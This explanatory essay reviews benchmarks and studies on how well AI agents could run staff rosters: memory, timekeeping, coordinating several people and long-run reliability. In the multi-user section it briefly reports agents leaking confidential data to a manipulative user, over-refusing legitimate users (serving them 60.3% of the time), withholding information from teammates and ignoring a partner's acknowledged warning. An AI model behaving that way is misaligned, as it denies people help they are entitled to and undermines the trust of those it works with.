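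GPT-4.1 responded correctly in 60.0% of the tasks when it had the whole conversation in its context window, but in 51.6% when it saw only the past messages that a search ranked as most similar. In a shop, a search for "Dev opens on Tuesday" may not find "the locksmith is closed until Thursday", because the two sentences have little in common.

The agent also has to think of searching, as Luna failed to do during the weeks of late arrivals.

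### Facts in view that the model doesn't use

Keeping everything in the context window doesn't solve the problem either. TriggerBench tests models on two versions of the same conversation. In one, the user asks directly where the cello is. In the other, the user only says "I've arrived", and the model has to bring up the cello unprompted. GPT-4o answered the direct question correctly at least 98% of the time, even in conversations of 100,000 tokens. It gave the unprompted warning over 90% of the time in the shortest conversations, but under 40% of the time in the longest. The model could still recall the fact when asked, but often failed to connect it with what the user had just said.

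Agents are more likely to miss a cue when they have other work to do. When the cue came with an unrelated request, GPT-4.1's rate of correct warnings halved, from 73.4% to 36.7%. Workers often send messages like this, such as "I'll open tomorrow, and can you resend the wifi password?" The model may send the password and miss that the worker has no key. Zhang and colleagues also had a reasoning model solve a competition maths problem between the fact and the cue. Its rate of correct warnings fell from about 76% after short reasoning to about 40% after the longest. An agent that has just spent an hour working on a broken checkout may be similarly likely to miss a cue.

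Newer models are much better at speaking up. GPT-5.2, on its high reasoning setting, gave 98.2% of the simple warnings, and 92.6% when the conversation was 40,000 tokens long. But when people had already solved the problem, it correctly kept quiet only 43.9% of the time. A manager like that would keep asking Dev about the key after Dev had collected it, and staff might stop reading its messages.

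Models also do worse when instructions arrive in pieces, as they often do at work. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave 15 models six kinds of writing and programming tasks, with the instructions either complete in one message or spread over several. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions were spread out. The models' reliability fell far more than their ability, and they usually did not recover after a mistake.

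Researchers disagree about the reason. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that models are able to do the task but misread what the user wants. Training results are consistent with the claim that models have the ability. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to imitate, over several turns, the answers they gave when they had all the information at once. The trained models reached 92–100% of their single-message performance. However, Chen and colleagues report that in May 2026 even the leading models still did worse over several turns than with a single message. A harness might avoid much of this gap by collecting the scattered facts about a shift and giving them to the model in one fresh message.

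### Judging how much time has passed

A manager who texts Chloe at 7:15 can sense by 7:45 that she has had long enough to reply. A language model has no internal clock and can only infer the time from text. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested how well agents keep track of time by telling them how long to work on a task, from about a minute to 60 hours, and timing them. Claude Fable 5.1 was typically off by a factor of 2.9, and GPT-6 Astra by a factor of 1.2. When asked to work 16 times longer on the same task, Fable worked 1.9 times longer and Astra 12.1 times longer. Swapping the two models' harnesses changed the results much less than swapping the models.

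The agents were largely reading the time from their records. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed the time information and asked the agents how long a run had taken, the typical error grew 1.9-fold for Fable, 2.5-fold for Astra and fivefold for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. These tests are only indirectly relevant to managing a shop, which doesn't require working for an exact length of time, but they suggest that an agent's harness should supply the time whenever it starts the agent.

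Timestamps may not be enough to keep an agent on track. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) examines whether agents look up information again when their copy is old, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko note that agents kept making mistakes even with timestamps. An agent could see that Dev wrote "I'm free on Thursdays" three months ago and not ask whether that is still true. Agents do better when someone calculates the elapsed or remaining time for them. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), negotiating agents nearly always reached a deal when the limit was a number of turns. When the limit was in clock time, they often did substantially better if they were told the time remaining at each turn.

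### When events arrive while the agent works

Most tests of agents pause simulated time while the model thinks, but *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) keeps it running. Its agents operate a simulated phone with email, messages, a calendar and other apps, and new messages can arrive at any point. In one task, the agent has to ask the user's colleagues who should order a cab, and order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes. Waiting for Chloe is the same kind of task on a longer timescale.

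GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting had the best overall score, 42.1%, but scored 0.0% on the tasks with deadlines. The best score on those tasks was 8.5%, from Claude 4 Sonnet with extended thinking. Slow reasoning was part of the problem, since GPT-5's score on the same tasks rose to 34.4% when Froger and colleagues stopped counting thinking time. It still failed about two-thirds of them for other reasons. The best model completed 42.1% of another group of tasks, in which something changed partway through, such as a friend proposing a new time for a meeting.

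The newest entries on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* date from September 2025, so current models would probably do much better. Three minutes is also a tighter deadline than most in a shop, where it rarely matters if a model thinks for a minute before texting someone.

### Things that nobody mentions

In Gaia2, the harness notifies the agent when something important happens. Many of the failures in the shop and café, such as the three days without staff and the missed bread orders, produced no notification. An agent that replies to every message within seconds can seem attentive and still miss these failures, because it acts only on what reaches it. It needs the initiative to check things that nobody has raised.

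Vending-Bench required less initiative than running a real shop. Its clock advanced only when the agent acted. *ARE* (2025), the paper on the software behind Gaia2, points out that the benchmark gave the agent all new events together each simulated morning. A real shop has no morning report unless someone sets one up.

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests initiative directly. It adapts a psychological test of prospective memory, which is remembering to do something at a future time or event, for language models. An agent goes through a simulated week of 80 steps with 81 tasks to carry out on cue, such as taking asthma medicine at 21:00 or booking an appointment when a slot opens. It also has to choose everyday activities, which serve as distractions. Eleven sources of information, including the clock and email, stay hidden until the agent checks them.

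The agents were worst at tasks that depended on checking a source other than the clock. In each of the eight set-ups that Liu and Gabriel tried, the agents did at most 16.7% of these tasks on time. The benchmark's makers had confirmed that an agent that checked the right sources could complete every task.

### Timed checks and lists of commitments

The obvious remedy for missing initiative is a timer that regularly reminds the agent to look around. PM-Bench compared several versions of this with other aids. Its main score, F1, combines missed actions with unnecessary ones:

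F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of due actions the agent took, FP the number of actions it took that weren't due, and FN the number of due actions it missed. An agent that takes six of ten due actions and two unnecessary ones scores 12 / (12 + 2 + 4), or 67%. These are the results across eight models:

| Set-up | Average F1 | Unnecessary actions (total) |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 60.0% | 199 |
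| To-do list that the agent updates at every step | 62.8% | 134 |
| Timed reminders that the agent can turn on | 65.1% | 178 |
| Automatic reminder every 60 minutes | 56.6% | 422 |
| Automatic reminder every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 489 |
| One coordinator with three specialist agents | 45.2% | 273 |

Automatic reminders more than doubled the number of unnecessary actions. In a café, these could include messaging staff at midnight or calling in a second worker for a shift that is already covered. The half-hourly reminder helped agents notice hidden changes, but they also acted when nothing was due. The group of agents checked the hidden sources far more often than any single agent and still did worse.

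The to-do list reduced unnecessary actions by a third, but it didn't help with tasks announced on one day and due on another, which are the tasks most like approved leave. Across the eight models, agents with the list did 21 of 56 such tasks on time, and agents without it did 25. No single aid was best for every model. GPT-5.4 did best with the optional reminders, at 79.1%, while GPT-5.3-Codex did best without any aid, at 78.9%.

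More structured lists work better. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a list called PRO-MEMORY. Each entry holds a goal, any condition for acting on it, whether the task is single or recurring, and links to the messages it came from. Suppose Ben asks the agent to confirm his leave once Chloe agrees to cover. If Chloe asks about the dates, her message is relevant, but it is too early to act. When she agrees, the agent writes to Ben. The system removes the entry only after that message is sent, so the agent neither forgets to confirm nor confirms twice.

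On PM-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 43.2% of due tasks without a memory system, 60.5% with ordinary search and 70.4% with PRO-MEMORY. Its false-alarm rate fell from 22.5% without memory to 10.0% with PRO-MEMORY. Bei and colleagues were testing their own design, and the best competing system was not far behind, at 64.2%. *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (2026) leaves even less to the model, which only interprets the messages while ordinary code tracks which commitments are still open. With this help, small models beat the best large-model result that Liu and Gabriel had published.

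People can also help by stating commitments explicitly. In TriggerBench, GPT-4.1 gave 57.4% of the warnings in one group of tasks when the user had only mentioned a fact, and 100% when the user had also asked for a reminder. In conversations of 40,000 tokens, the rates were 31.5% and 80.6%. A message such as "I've got the dentist on Friday" is therefore less risky if it adds "please take me off the roster."

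### An authoritative roster outside the model

The same reasoning supports keeping one authoritative roster in a database, where the agent can request changes but cannot rewrite the record from memory. The harness would load the relevant days, with approved leave and opening hours, each time the agent runs, so the agent wouldn't need to remember the roster or think to search for it. DyadMem found that most deletions were wrong, which is a good reason to have code check each change before accepting it.

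None of these experiments tried such a roster with real staff, but TriggerBench tested something similar, a memory system that kept important facts permanently in the model's instructions. When a cue came with a distracting request, GPT-4.1 gave 53.9% of the warnings with this system and 36.7% without it. But the share of cases in which it correctly kept quiet fell from 76.8% to 54.7%. Facts kept permanently in the instructions need regular pruning, or the agent will keep acting on old ones.

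A roster in a database also allows a better kind of timed check. Every evening, a short program could compare the next two weeks of shifts with the opening hours and start the agent only if it finds a gap. The agent would then receive a specific problem, such as nobody working on Thursday, whereas PM-Bench's reminders were general prompts to look around. This check would have caught Luna's three empty days without relying on the model's memory, provided the opening hours were correct. It would not catch a swap that two workers agreed on but never reported, because the roster would still look full.

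## Why is dealing with several people harder than dealing with one?

AI agents can do very well with one person at a time, and the best evidence comes from job interviews. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a recruitment company that hires customer service staff in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, the company received 70,884 applications and found 67,056 eligible. A random draw assigned 40,103 of these to an AI voice agent, 13,557 to a human interviewer, and 13,396 to a group that could choose between the two.

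Both kinds of interviewer followed the same guide, which had up to 14 topics, and a full interview took 10 to 20 minutes. The agent told applicants at the start that it was an AI. A human recruiter then reviewed the interview and the applicant's score on a language and reasoning test, and decided whether to make an offer.

Applicants interviewed by the AI received an offer 9.73% of the time, 12% more often than the 8.70% for those interviewed by a human. They were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still have it a month later. The extra offers explain part of this, but among people who had accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were still 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to last the month. Nearly half of the company's recruiters had predicted lower retention, and only 13% had predicted higher. When applicants could choose, 78% chose the AI, although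 5% of those assigned to it ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI.

Recruiters scored their own interviews, but the AI's interviews were scored by a recruiter who had not conducted them. This difference may explain some of the extra offers. It explains the retention result less well, since more lenient scoring would normally let in people who leave sooner. In the revised *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), Jabarian and Henkel add that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. They attribute the gain to consistency, because the agent's interviews varied less than those of many different recruiters, though it still followed up on individual answers.

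The task suited an agent. Everything it needed was in the guide or came from the person on the phone, and a recording preserved the result. The agent didn't have to promise anything or pass on what it learned to anyone else. No interview depended on another, so a misunderstanding with one applicant didn't harm the next interview. Luna also interviewed people by phone, but most of its trouble began after it hired them.

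### What each extra person adds

Some of the information an agent needs is private. Ana may tell it about a hospital appointment that she doesn't want Ben to know about. The agent then has to plan around the appointment, and may have to explain to Ben why he is working on Friday without mentioning it.

People also want things that conflict. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe the agent's task as choosing the action *a* that maximises

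w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a).

Uᵢ(a) measures how well action a serves person i, and wᵢ is the weight given to that person's interests. Rules exclude some actions, such as showing a salary to someone not entitled to see it. With one person, the weight makes no difference. If Ana and Ben both want the same Friday off, the weights determine who gets it, and the agent can't work them out from the two messages. Somebody has to set them, for instance with a rule that the earlier request wins. An agent that grants each request as it arrives in effect gives all the weight to whoever is writing.

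Dealing with several people is also harder because they have authority over different decisions. The owner decides whether the shop opens on Sunday, but Ben decides whether he will work on his day off. If Ben writes that the owner has agreed to close on Sunday, the agent has to judge whether to rely on his word.

Finally, common ground takes more work to establish as the staff grows, because the agent has to keep track of who has been told what. If Chloe is working on Saturday, a staff of three raises three questions about who knows this and six about who knows that a particular colleague knows it. For n people, that makes n + n(n − 1) = n² questions about a single fact, or 25 for a staff of five. Human teams rarely keep track of all this, and instead hold a meeting or pin up a notice so that everyone gets the same information and can see that the others have it too.

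Yang and colleagues argue that training prepares models badly for dealing with several people. The usual training format attributes every instruction to a single "user", and training on human preferences typically scores each answer with one number, as if there were one person to please. The chat interfaces they tested had no separate roles for different people, so the researchers had to put everyone's messages, labelled with names, into one user's message. Besides remembering the messages, an agent has to consider who is asking. *GroupMemBench* (2026), a test of memory for group conversations, includes questions whose right answer depends on the asker, as it would for "When do I start tomorrow?"

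### A shift swap with three versions

Suppose Ana is due to work on Friday, Ben on Saturday and Chloe on Sunday, each alone. On Monday, Ana asks for Friday off. The agent finds that it can cover all three days by moving Ben to Friday, Chloe to Saturday and Ana to Sunday.

The agent asks Ben to take Ana's Friday shift. Ben says he can if he gets Saturday off, and the agent agrees. Ben assumes Ana will work his Saturday in return, but the agent asks Chloe to work it instead of her Sunday shift, and she accepts. The agent then writes to Ana, "Good news, Ben has your Friday", and doesn't mention that Chloe's Sunday shift now needs cover. Ana thinks Ben is doing her a favour and books a train for the weekend.

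| | Agent's roster | What Ana believes | What Ben believes | What Chloe believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | Ben | Ben | Ben | Ana |
| Saturday | Chloe | Ben | Ana | Chloe |
| Sunday | Ana | Chloe | Chloe | Somebody else |

The right person turns up on Friday and Saturday, but on Sunday the shop stays shut. Every message the agent sent was true, and it has forgotten nothing. An evening check of the schedule would find no gaps, because Ana is listed for Sunday.

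One message to all three could have prevented this: "Friday Ben, Saturday Chloe, Sunday Ana, but only if all of you say yes." The agent would then have to wait for three replies, keep the old roster until they came, and tell everyone the outcome. If Chloe refused after Ben had accepted, the agent would need to tell Ben that he was still working on Saturday. The message would also show Ben and Chloe that Ana's shift was moving, even if it left out her reason, and she may have wanted to keep her plans quiet.

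### When someone else has to act

By 2024, researchers were adding colleagues to tests of office agents. *TheAgentCompany* (2024) gave agents 175 tasks in a simulated software company, where they had to browse the web, write code and communicate with simulated co-workers. The models it tested are now outdated, and dealing with colleagues is only one of many reasons an agent can fail such a task.

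*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of working through another person. Its agent works on a phone company's help desk and can change the customer's account, but only the customer can restart the phone or turn off airplane mode. A language model plays the customer and can take 30 different actions on a simulated phone. For comparison, the agent also attempted the same problems while controlling both the account and the phone.

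When the agent had to guide the customer, GPT-4.1's success rate fell by 18%, to 34%, and o4-mini's fell by 25%, to 42%. These drops appear to be in percentage points. When working through a customer, the agent almost never solved problems that took more than seven actions. It generally did better when the simulated customer was an office administrator who was comfortable with phones than when it was a retired librarian who found them overwhelming. When Barres and colleagues gave the agent the full list of correct steps, its scores rose, so working out the solution had been part of the difficulty. The agent still had to talk the customer through each step.

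These scores are from spring 2025, and current models almost certainly do much better. But an AI agent managing a shop is still in the help desk's position. It can't unlock a door or count the milk, so it has to ask someone to do it and then find out whether they did.

### The same meeting with one organiser

Yang and colleagues also tested 26 models on serving several people at once. In one task, the agent had to ask simulated employees when they were available and find a meeting time that suited every required attendee. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, succeeded most often, in 80.1% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 69.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 68.5%.

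To find out how much of the difficulty came from the number of people, they replaced the participants with one organiser, who answered from everybody's calendar. The times and constraints stayed the same. Four older models took this test, once with the availability provided at the start and once with some of it provided only on request:

| Model | Provided at start: several people | Provided at start: one organiser | On request: several people | On request: one organiser |
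|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.4% | 89.7% | 59.3% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 94.4% | 56.5% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.0% | 76.9% | 50.9% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 68.9% | 90.3% | 70.7% | 85.9% |

Dealing with one organiser instead of several employees raised success by 15 to 32 points. Having to ask for missing information had a smaller effect. It lowered success by 4 to 17 points for three of the models when they dealt with the organiser. Keeping track of who had said what therefore seems to have been harder than scheduling or asking for information. However, part of the gap may come from the simulated employees, since several of them have more chances to make a mistake than one organiser does. When Yang and colleagues used a weaker model to play the employees, success fell by 3 to 28 points.

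Conflicting instructions hurt the best models less. In a task where people such as a chief executive and an engineer sometimes ask for incompatible things, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out its instructions correctly 94.2% of the time when people agreed and 86.8% when they didn't. For GLM-5.3 the figures were 94.2% and 91.2%. Yang and colleagues then kept only the person with the most authority in the conflicting cases. GPT-4o mini improved by 5.8 points and Qwen3-30B by 11.0, but GPT-5.2 hardly changed and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got worse. The other people's requests were probably not the main problem for these two stronger models.

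Models can also misjudge who is in charge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6.7 points when the instructions gave the final say to someone with a junior title, though the other three models were unaffected. A small shop may well work this way, with the longest-serving part-timer deciding about the keys.

Adding people to a conversation sometimes made an agent more careful, even too careful. In a third task, the agent had to share confidential information only with people entitled to it. GPT-5.2 leaked some of it in 32% of conversations when alone with someone trying to trick it, but never when legitimate users were also present. In these mixed groups, however, it served the legitimate users only 60.3% of the time, compared with 99.5% when it was alone with one of them. A shop agent with this problem might refuse to tell Chloe her own hours in order to keep Ana's appointment secret.

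### Knowing when to speak

A group chat lets everyone see the same version of a plan, but the agent has to judge when to speak. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, studied this using 35 typed conversations in which 89 people discussed research or planned a trip or event. Afterwards, the participants wrote 384 messages that could have helped their group and marked where each should have appeared. Fifteen models then received each message and only had to choose when to send it.

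When the models followed the conversation turn by turn, they chose a moment that at least one participant considered ideal for 19.0% of the messages. They chose a moment that was too early for everyone 46.4% of the time and too late only 1.0% of the time. When the same models could see the whole conversation, they found an ideal moment for 57.8% of the messages. They were better at recognising a good moment afterwards than at deciding during the conversation whether to wait for a better one.

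People also found it difficult. Outsiders who had to decide live chose an ideal moment 23.7% of the time, a small lead that could be due to chance because they made only 192 choices. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, reached 32.8%. Even the participants agreed unanimously on the ideal moment for only 30% of the messages.

In their written reasoning, the models justified speaking by the message's relevance in 92.8% of cases and explicitly considered waiting in 0.14%, which may explain why they were early. A question about Sunday's cover is just as relevant at midnight as at nine in the morning, so an agent that checks only for relevance could easily send messages like Mona's at night.

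In spoken conversation, an agent has to know when to stop talking as well as when to start. *Duplex-MPE* (2026) places a voice assistant among three or four people in 2,000 scenarios. The assistant has to infer who each remark is meant for and fall silent if someone else answers a question first.

### Agents as teammates

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested two coding agents working as a team, with no people involved. In each of 652 tasks, the agents had to add different features to the same program, working in separate copies and sending each other messages. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25% of the tasks, about half as often as one agent that did both jobs. Those models date from 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the ways the pairs failed are still informative.

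The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. The messages reduced clashing edits but didn't produce significantly more working programs. In one case, two agents agreed exactly which lines each would change but never discussed what values their code should use. The shift swap has the same flaw, since Ben and the agent agreed on his days but not on what Ana would do in return.

Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failures to find the causes. In 42%, one agent had clearly explained its plan, but the other acted as if it hadn't. Broken promises accounted for 32%, and poor communication, such as unanswered questions, for 26%. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes an agent that went ahead with its plan after acknowledging its partner's warning that the plan would cause a conflict.

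On a set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. This decline is steeper than it would be if each extra agent only added another feature that had to work, and the features succeeded or failed independently. In that case, the result for two agents would imply about 57% for three and 47% for four.

Pairs of agents that began with a plan had clashing edits in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% for pairs that didn't. In the successful runs, both agents also tended to confirm who would do what. A manager can do the same by sending everyone the whole plan first and asking each person to confirm it.

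Pairing two agents is a harsher test than pairing an agent with a competent human colleague, who can point out that a plan makes no sense. Khatua and colleagues still expect the same abilities to matter with people, and think agents can learn them through training. Greater general ability may not be enough. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, agents were told to maximise the group's revenue, but OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it.

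### Experiments with AI managers

*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) made GPT-5 the manager of simulated human and AI workers in 20 workflows. In workflows with many actions, such as launching an airline, the manager completed much more by assigning every task at the start than by deciding step by step. Deciding step by step was slow because unfinished human work held up the tasks that depended on it. Assigning everything at once would work less well with staff who reply with a condition, as Ben did.

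So far, AI managers of human teams have had much less to do. In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), teams of three people tried to identify a robber. The AI manager evaluated them and chose the best player, who received a £0.50 bonus, but it didn't divide up the work. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) comes closer to coordination, with a model that leads text discussions among three people and decides when to step in. Neither manager had to keep a promise made the week before. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned workers to a human or an AI shift manager yet, as Jabarian and Henkel did for interviews.

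### Are simulated people a fair test?

The customers in τ²-bench and the employees in the meeting task were language models, and real people behave differently. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer service tasks. The simulated users volunteered more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong. An agent has an easier job when it doesn't have to ask for missing facts, so its scores should be higher with simulated users than with real people.

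Simulated users also make mistakes, which has the opposite effect. Barres and colleagues checked samples of conversations by hand and found that the simulated customer had made an error in 47% of those about airlines, 40% of those about shopping and 16% of those about phones. The error made the task impossible in 13%, 12% and 6% of conversations respectively, and the failure counted against the agent. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that simulation made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. Changing the model that played the user changed success rates by up to 9 points.

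On the whole, simulation probably makes agents look better at coordinating staff than they would be with real people. Simulated employees answer when the agent asks and usually state their availability plainly, whereas real ones leave a message unread for a day or reply vaguely that it "should be fine". But real colleagues also talk to each other, which can reveal conflicts the agent missed. Ben might run into Ana on Thursday, thank her for taking his Saturday shift, and learn that she has a train to catch that day.

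## How reliable must an agent be to run a roster for months?

An agent that rarely makes mistakes will still make some over several months, because running a roster takes many small steps. Suppose a shop has two shifts a day, or 14 a week, and each shift takes four steps: assign somebody, tell them, get their confirmation, and check shortly before the shift that they are coming. That makes 56 steps a week. If the agent gets each step right with probability p, and a mistake on one step doesn't affect the others, the chance of a week with no mistakes is p⁵⁶.

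| Success per step | Error-free week | Error-free 12 weeks | Average mistakes in 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 57% | 0.1% | 6.7 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 51% | 0.7 |
| 99.99% | 99.4% | 93.5% | 0.07 |

An agent that gets 99 steps in 100 right makes a mistake in more than four weeks out of ten, even though most employers would be pleased with a person that accurate. For a 95% chance of twelve weeks without a mistake, an owner would need an agent that makes about one mistake in 13,000 steps.

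Checking an agent's work can make up much of the shortfall in reliability without a better model. If a check catches nine in ten mistakes early enough to fix them, an agent that fails on 1% of steps leaves only 0.1% of steps wrong (0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001), the same as an unchecked agent with 99.9% accuracy. A second, equally good check that is independent of the first would raise the equivalent accuracy to 99.99%.

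Independence is hard to achieve, though. For instance, the evening comparison of the roster with the opening hours misses unreported swaps. If the comparison can't detect a fifth of the mistakes, running it more often will never raise a 99% agent above the equivalent of 99.8%, which gives a 26% chance of twelve clean weeks. A second check has to use different information, for example by asking all the workers on Sunday which shifts they expect to work.

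### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI agent has a constant risk of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. The chance of success then halves with each fixed increase in task length, as a radioactive sample halves with each fixed period of time. If h is the length at which an agent succeeds half the time, its chance of completing a task of length t is

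S(t) = (1/2)^(t/h).

Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord suggests that long tasks consist of many subtasks and that failing any one of them means failing the whole task. The figure of 56 steps rests on the same assumption.

To find the length at which the agent succeeds with probability p, set S(t) equal to p and solve for t:

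t = h × ln p / ln 0.5.

For 99% success, this gives a fraction of 0.01005 / 0.6931 = 0.0145, or about 1/69. An agent that completes half of its ten-hour tasks would therefore reach 99% only on tasks shorter than nine minutes. The fraction is about a third for 80% success and 1/693 for 99.9%.

The same numbers apply to the roster, with steps in place of minutes. At 99% accuracy per step, the agent's half-life is 69 steps, or a little over a week. Raising accuracy by less than one percentage point, to 99.9%, makes the half-life ten times as long, at 693 steps or just over twelve weeks. This is why the agent's chance of running the roster for twelve weeks without an error was almost exactly even.

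Ord tested the model on 170 tasks from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It fitted the agents' results roughly as well as METR's own curve, which has one more parameter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had a 50% success rate on 59-minute tasks and 80% on 15-minute tasks. The ratio of those times is about a quarter, where the model predicts a third. The model fitted human results less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so the model predicts a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but theirs was still above 20%. People may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or the human curve may combine people of different ability, which would produce the same pattern.

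### Why the risk doesn't stay constant

Newer figures for agents also don't fit the model. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often coding agents complete the company's own research tasks without human help. In October they completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Under the model, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so they should have completed 21% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks, but they completed 35%. In March they completed 23% of the shorter tasks, so the model predicts 5% for the longer ones, but they completed 13%.

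One possible explanation is that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. In 2026 Ord abandoned the constant-risk hypothesis and concluded that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that a curve of success against task length can't establish such a decline, because differences between tasks can produce the same curve.

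Suppose half of all shops are quiet enough for an agent to get 99.9% of steps right, and the other half are so chaotic that it gets 99% right. On average, 76% of the shops have a clean first week, and 26% have twelve clean weeks in a row, nearly all of them quiet shops. If every shop had a 76% chance of a clean week each week, only 4% would have twelve in a row. The failure rate among the shops that are still error-free falls from week to week, although no agent has improved.

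Repeated attempts at the same tasks can help separate the two explanations. If an agent fails at a constant rate λ, its chance of succeeding four times in a row on a task of length t is (e^(−λt))⁴ = e^(−4λt), which equals its chance of succeeding once on a task four times as long. This holds for every λ, and so for any mixture of easy and hard tasks, provided that longer tasks aren't harder per minute. The task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding once should therefore be four times the length at which it has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data that found a ratio of only 2.3 to 2.4. In Zhao's model, that implies that the risk of failure rises during a task, the opposite of what Ord later concluded.

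This reading also assumes that the start of a long task is as hard as the same work would be by itself. Zhao tested this in four experiments on a synthetic task, using two open reasoning models. In all four, the models were less accurate on the first steps when the prompt asked for twice as many steps, although the first steps were the same in both versions. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the biggest cause. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns (2025)* also uses synthetic tasks to measure long execution, and compares ordinary models with "thinking" ones. If Zhao's result carries over to rosters, an agent that plans a month at once will make more mistakes in the first week than one that plans only that week.

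In a shop, mistakes also come in clusters. An agent that has recorded Ben's leave under the wrong Friday will assign him a shift on the Friday he is away, tell him about it, ask him to confirm and check that he is coming. If mistakes always affected all four steps of a shift together, with the same 1% of steps wrong on average, the chance of a clean week would be 0.99¹⁴, or 87%, instead of 57%. The owner would see fewer bad weeks, but in those weeks the agent's own final check would not catch the mistake.

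Ben can also interrupt the sequence by replying that he is away on Friday. The agent then finds somebody else and the shop opens on time. The 56-step calculation still counts that week as a failure because something went wrong, so it overstates how often the shop fails to open on time.

### Succeeding every time

A 50% success rate means something between always completing half of the tasks and completing each task half the time, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao reports that, across METR's data, all of an agent's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

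Researchers measure consistency with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task. They estimate it from a series of trial runs by calculating the share of all possible sets of k runs in which every run succeeded. An agent that succeeds in six of eight runs has an average score of 75%, but its pass^2 is 54% (15 of 28 pairs) and its pass^4 is 21% (15 of 70 sets of four).

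Two agents with the same average accuracy can differ in ways that matter a lot to an owner. Suppose each handles 90% of leave requests correctly. The first is always right on nine kinds of request and always wrong on the tenth, such as requests at the end of a message about something else. The second has a 90% chance of being right on any request. Averaged over the ten kinds, pass¹² (the chance of being right twelve times out of twelve) is 90% for the first agent and 28% for the second. The first is easier to work with because the owner can ask staff to send leave requests separately, while no such rule would help with the second. But a worker who always puts leave requests at the end of messages about something else would be better off with the second agent, because the first would get every request wrong.

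*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency as one of four dimensions of reliability, drawn from fields such as safety engineering. Robustness is how well an agent copes when conditions change, such as when the text-messaging service goes down. Predictability is whether it can recognise that it is likely to fail, which it must do to ask the owner in time. Safety depends on how bad the consequences are when it fails. The paper argues that greater capability doesn't automatically make an agent more reliable, so researchers need to measure reliability separately. The 56-step calculation leaves out safety, since it counts a late reminder and an illegal month without a day off as one mistake each.

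### What METR's time horizons measure

METR publishes the best-known time horizons. It times skilled people on its tasks, or estimates how long they would need, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that leading models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

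The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. Most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates. This was already a problem in January, when METR (2026) had measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Cotra (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but never changed the doubling time by more than 10%.

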